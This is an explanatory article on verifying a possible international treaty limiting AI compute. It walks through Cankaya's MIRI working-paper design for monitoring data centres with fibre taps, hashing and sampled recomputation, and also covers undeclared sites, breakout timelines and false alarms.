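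Evidence of tampering is also little use to an exporter who has no right to inspect. The buyer's government can refuse entry, and then nobody outside will see a broken seal. Ansari's standard therefore suits a treaty better than export controls.

Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but judges that counting computations on the chip, proving how a model was trained and building off-switches into the hardware all still need research. These ratings are based on one author's reading of published work, and secret programmes may be further along. Still, the ratings suggest that the first treaty on AI computing would have to rely mainly on inspectors.

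### Why one detection can be enough

An attacker who breaks into a company's network can usually fail many times and try again. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is in a different position, because one discovery may cost it the other side's restraint. Cankaya builds his verification system around such a covert adversary, a concept he takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. The state has no reason to cheat if

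*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *L* what the state loses when it is caught and *G* what it expects to gain. If a secret training run is worth $10 billion to the state and exposure would cost it $50 billion, a detection chance above 20 per cent is enough.

The chance of discovery also accumulates over time. A state with a 1 per cent risk of discovery each day has only about a 2.6 per cent chance of staying undetected for a year. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect checks instead of looking for a perfect one.

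However, the numbers in the formula are hard to know. A government that believes advanced AI will decide a war may put *G* so high that no realistic penalty deters it. It may also expect its partners to overlook a violation rather than give up the treaty, which lowers *L*.

### A verification system around untrusted chips

Cankaya's working paper for MIRI describes a system that two hostile states could add to existing data centres. The state that owns the site has to show that it follows the rules, such as running only approved models. The inspecting state checks this, but may also try to steal the models. The design has to protect both sides, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

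**Guarding the site.** Cameras, sensors or guards continuously watch the outer perimeter, the people who enter and the equipment they touch. The inspecting state's sensors monitor the site for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors also examine randomly chosen parts of the monitoring equipment, including simple optical components that both sides can take to a laboratory. They do not have to prove that a complex chip is free of backdoors.

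**Tapping the links.** The site's accelerators work in groups of perhaps a few hundred, and each group's only permitted outside connections are monitored fibres. A fused-glass splitter sends a copy of the light in each fibre to a network tap, a simple device without software. When the accelerators run finished models, these fibres carry the prompts and answers, while the much heavier traffic between accelerators stays inside the group.

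Training is harder to monitor because it may involve the whole cluster, so the inspectors would need either one very large group or taps on much faster links. Engineers don't yet know whether simple splitters work reliably at those speeds.

The tap calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of each batch of data and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state. The owner keeps the data and writes a list of what each batch contains. The owner cannot later replace a forbidden request with a harmless one, because the replacement would have a different hash.

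The tap might hide secrets in its messages, so the owner receives a copy of every hash and recalculates it. The owner's equipment also retransmits the hashes as new light, using the optical conversion described earlier, to remove anything hidden in the signal. The tap receives a copy of what was sent, so the owner cannot alter the hashes undetected. The time stamps have to come from outside the tap because it could hide information in their last digits.

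**Recomputing a sample.** Later, the inspecting state picks hashes at random, and the owner must supply the data behind them to a sealed-off computer room inside its own facility. The room contains at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, including one that the owner trusts, one that the inspecting state trusts and one that a third party trusts.

Each cluster checks the hashes, repeats the computation and looks for forbidden uses. The room releases a result only if all three agree, and the result normally reveals just that the sample passed. Missing data or a wrong hash counts as a failed check.

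The machines that repeat the computation may also be untrustworthy. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device give an ordinary accelerator the inputs but not the claimed result, so that a manipulated accelerator can't copy the expected answer.

The number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. About 3,000 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation that affects 0.1 per cent of the records, whether there are a million records or a billion.

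The owner might keep a forbidden model in memory and use it between recorded jobs. To prevent this, the inspectors overwrite all of the memory with random data, then ask for pieces of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the owner must delete some to make room for anything else. Hiding one gigabyte on an 80-gigabyte accelerator would displace 1.25 per cent of the data, and checking 300 randomly chosen pieces would have about a 98 per cent chance of revealing the gap.

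The owner could store the missing data on another server, but fetching it takes about 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with roughly 0.1 microseconds from local memory. Nobody has yet shown that an outside device can reliably measure this difference across a data centre's network. Wiping a group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and wiping its storage drives would take hours.

### What the monitored chip does not have to do

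This system checks what enters and leaves the group of accelerators and whether the declared work explains it. It therefore works with existing accelerators, which need no secret key, attestation or tamper-responding enclosure. Their owner can open them and read every fuse without learning how to forge a hash in the inspectors' records.

Security then depends entirely on the boundary. A hidden fibre or transmitter would let the owner use the accelerators without leaving a record, so the system needs the shielding and filters described earlier. These may still let through a few kilobits per second, which is too slow for joint training but enough for short instructions and answers.

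The inspectors can also compare the recorded work with the accelerators' capacity. If the records cover only half of the computation that a group of accelerators could have done, the owner has to show that the group was idle the rest of the time. Cankaya refers to unpublished work on this method, so it is hard to judge how small a hidden workload the method could reveal.

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware and to be deployable within months, but these are requirements rather than measured results. Parts of the system exist, such as the commercial taps that stock exchanges use, but nobody has tested the complete system against a hostile team. The paper is a draft, and Cankaya asks experts to find its mistakes.

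### Sites that nobody declared

Inspectors can't tap a data centre they don't know about, so the state could declare most of its chips and use the rest at an undeclared site. Even an inventory that is 99 per cent complete would miss 16,000 of 1.6 million accelerators, as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.

A large undeclared data centre is hard to hide. In racks like NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, 16,000 accelerators would draw about 27 megawatts, and Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal the heat from such sites. Electricity records and registers of manufactured chips provide further clues. The treaty could also allow short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

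Each method has gaps. AI training cannot be distinguished from a climate simulation by its heat and power use, and Ansari found no study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. A state could divide the accelerators among 50 sites of about half a megawatt each. Companies have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread over several continents, though it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the largest training runs.

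The inspectors' best protection is to count chips from the factory onwards, while only a few companies can make advanced ones. This misses chips that a state bought or smuggled before the count began, and any made in a secret domestic factory.

### When the state stops hiding

A state can also expel the inspectors. The verification system cannot then stop it from using the accelerators, which work just as well without taps. The other side learns of the breach at once, and how useful that warning is depends on how long the state needs to gain an advantage.

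Suppose the state wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and each accelerator performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> per second in practice. Training would take about six months with 16,000 accelerators, or about a month with 100,000. By comparison, North Korea tested its first nuclear device almost four years after it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002. The other parties to an AI treaty would have far less time to respond. If the state was already running approved models, it could put them to forbidden uses the same day.

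The treaty could lengthen the warning time by limiting the number of accelerators in any one country, or by placing some in countries that neither side controls. Licences or enclosures that disable the chips would help more if they could be made to withstand a state's attacks. It may work best to combine taps that detect secret violations now with controls in later generations of chips that slow an open violation.

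### Errors that look like cheating

A state that fails a recomputation check may blame a fault, sometimes correctly, because a memory error or a mistake in the inspection software can also cause a failure. With a million checks a day and one false alarm per million, inspectors would face about one false alarm every day. If they treat every failed check as a violation, the treaty will soon collapse, but if they dismiss them all as faults, a state can cheat without being caught.

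Cankaya proposes measuring the normal error rate before the system goes into use. The two sides would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or intent. He leaves the details open, and the last step may be political, because a government that does not want to confront its partner can always ask for another investigation.

### Secrets at risk during inspection

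The owner has good reason to fear leaks from the computer room where the inspecting state's machines handle its weights and customer data. MIRI's limit of a few kilobits per second is much too high for this room, since Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits could matter. The owner therefore needs stricter shielding there than around its ordinary servers. The room may need only about three racks, which makes the extra shielding more practical.

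The rule that all three clusters must agree creates a small leak. A malicious cluster can deliberately give a wrong answer, and the resulting interruption sends one bit to its government. Sending a 256-bit secret would take 256 such faults, or almost five years if the treaty allowed one unexplained fault per week. The two sides therefore have to agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate any machine that exceeds it.

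Inspectors can also memorise what they see or smuggle out a device. Cankaya suggests using teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another. Zero-knowledge proofs would be safer, because the inspecting state's machines would never handle the owner's data. He treats them as a later replacement for the computer room, once they become efficient enough.

### Seals as an additional check

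Sealing the equipment and occasionally comparing the seals with photographs taken at installation costs less than using guards and cameras. But a state can obtain the same seals and practise until it can open and restore one, or replace it with a forgery.

As with enclosures that erase keys, secretly opening many sealed cabinets is much harder than opening one, but the state may need to alter only one tap. If it finds a method that never leaves a visible mark, it can open every cabinet.

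Seals are therefore only an extra layer in Cankaya's system. Before relying on one, the inspecting state should have its own specialists try to defeat it, and change the design if they succeed.
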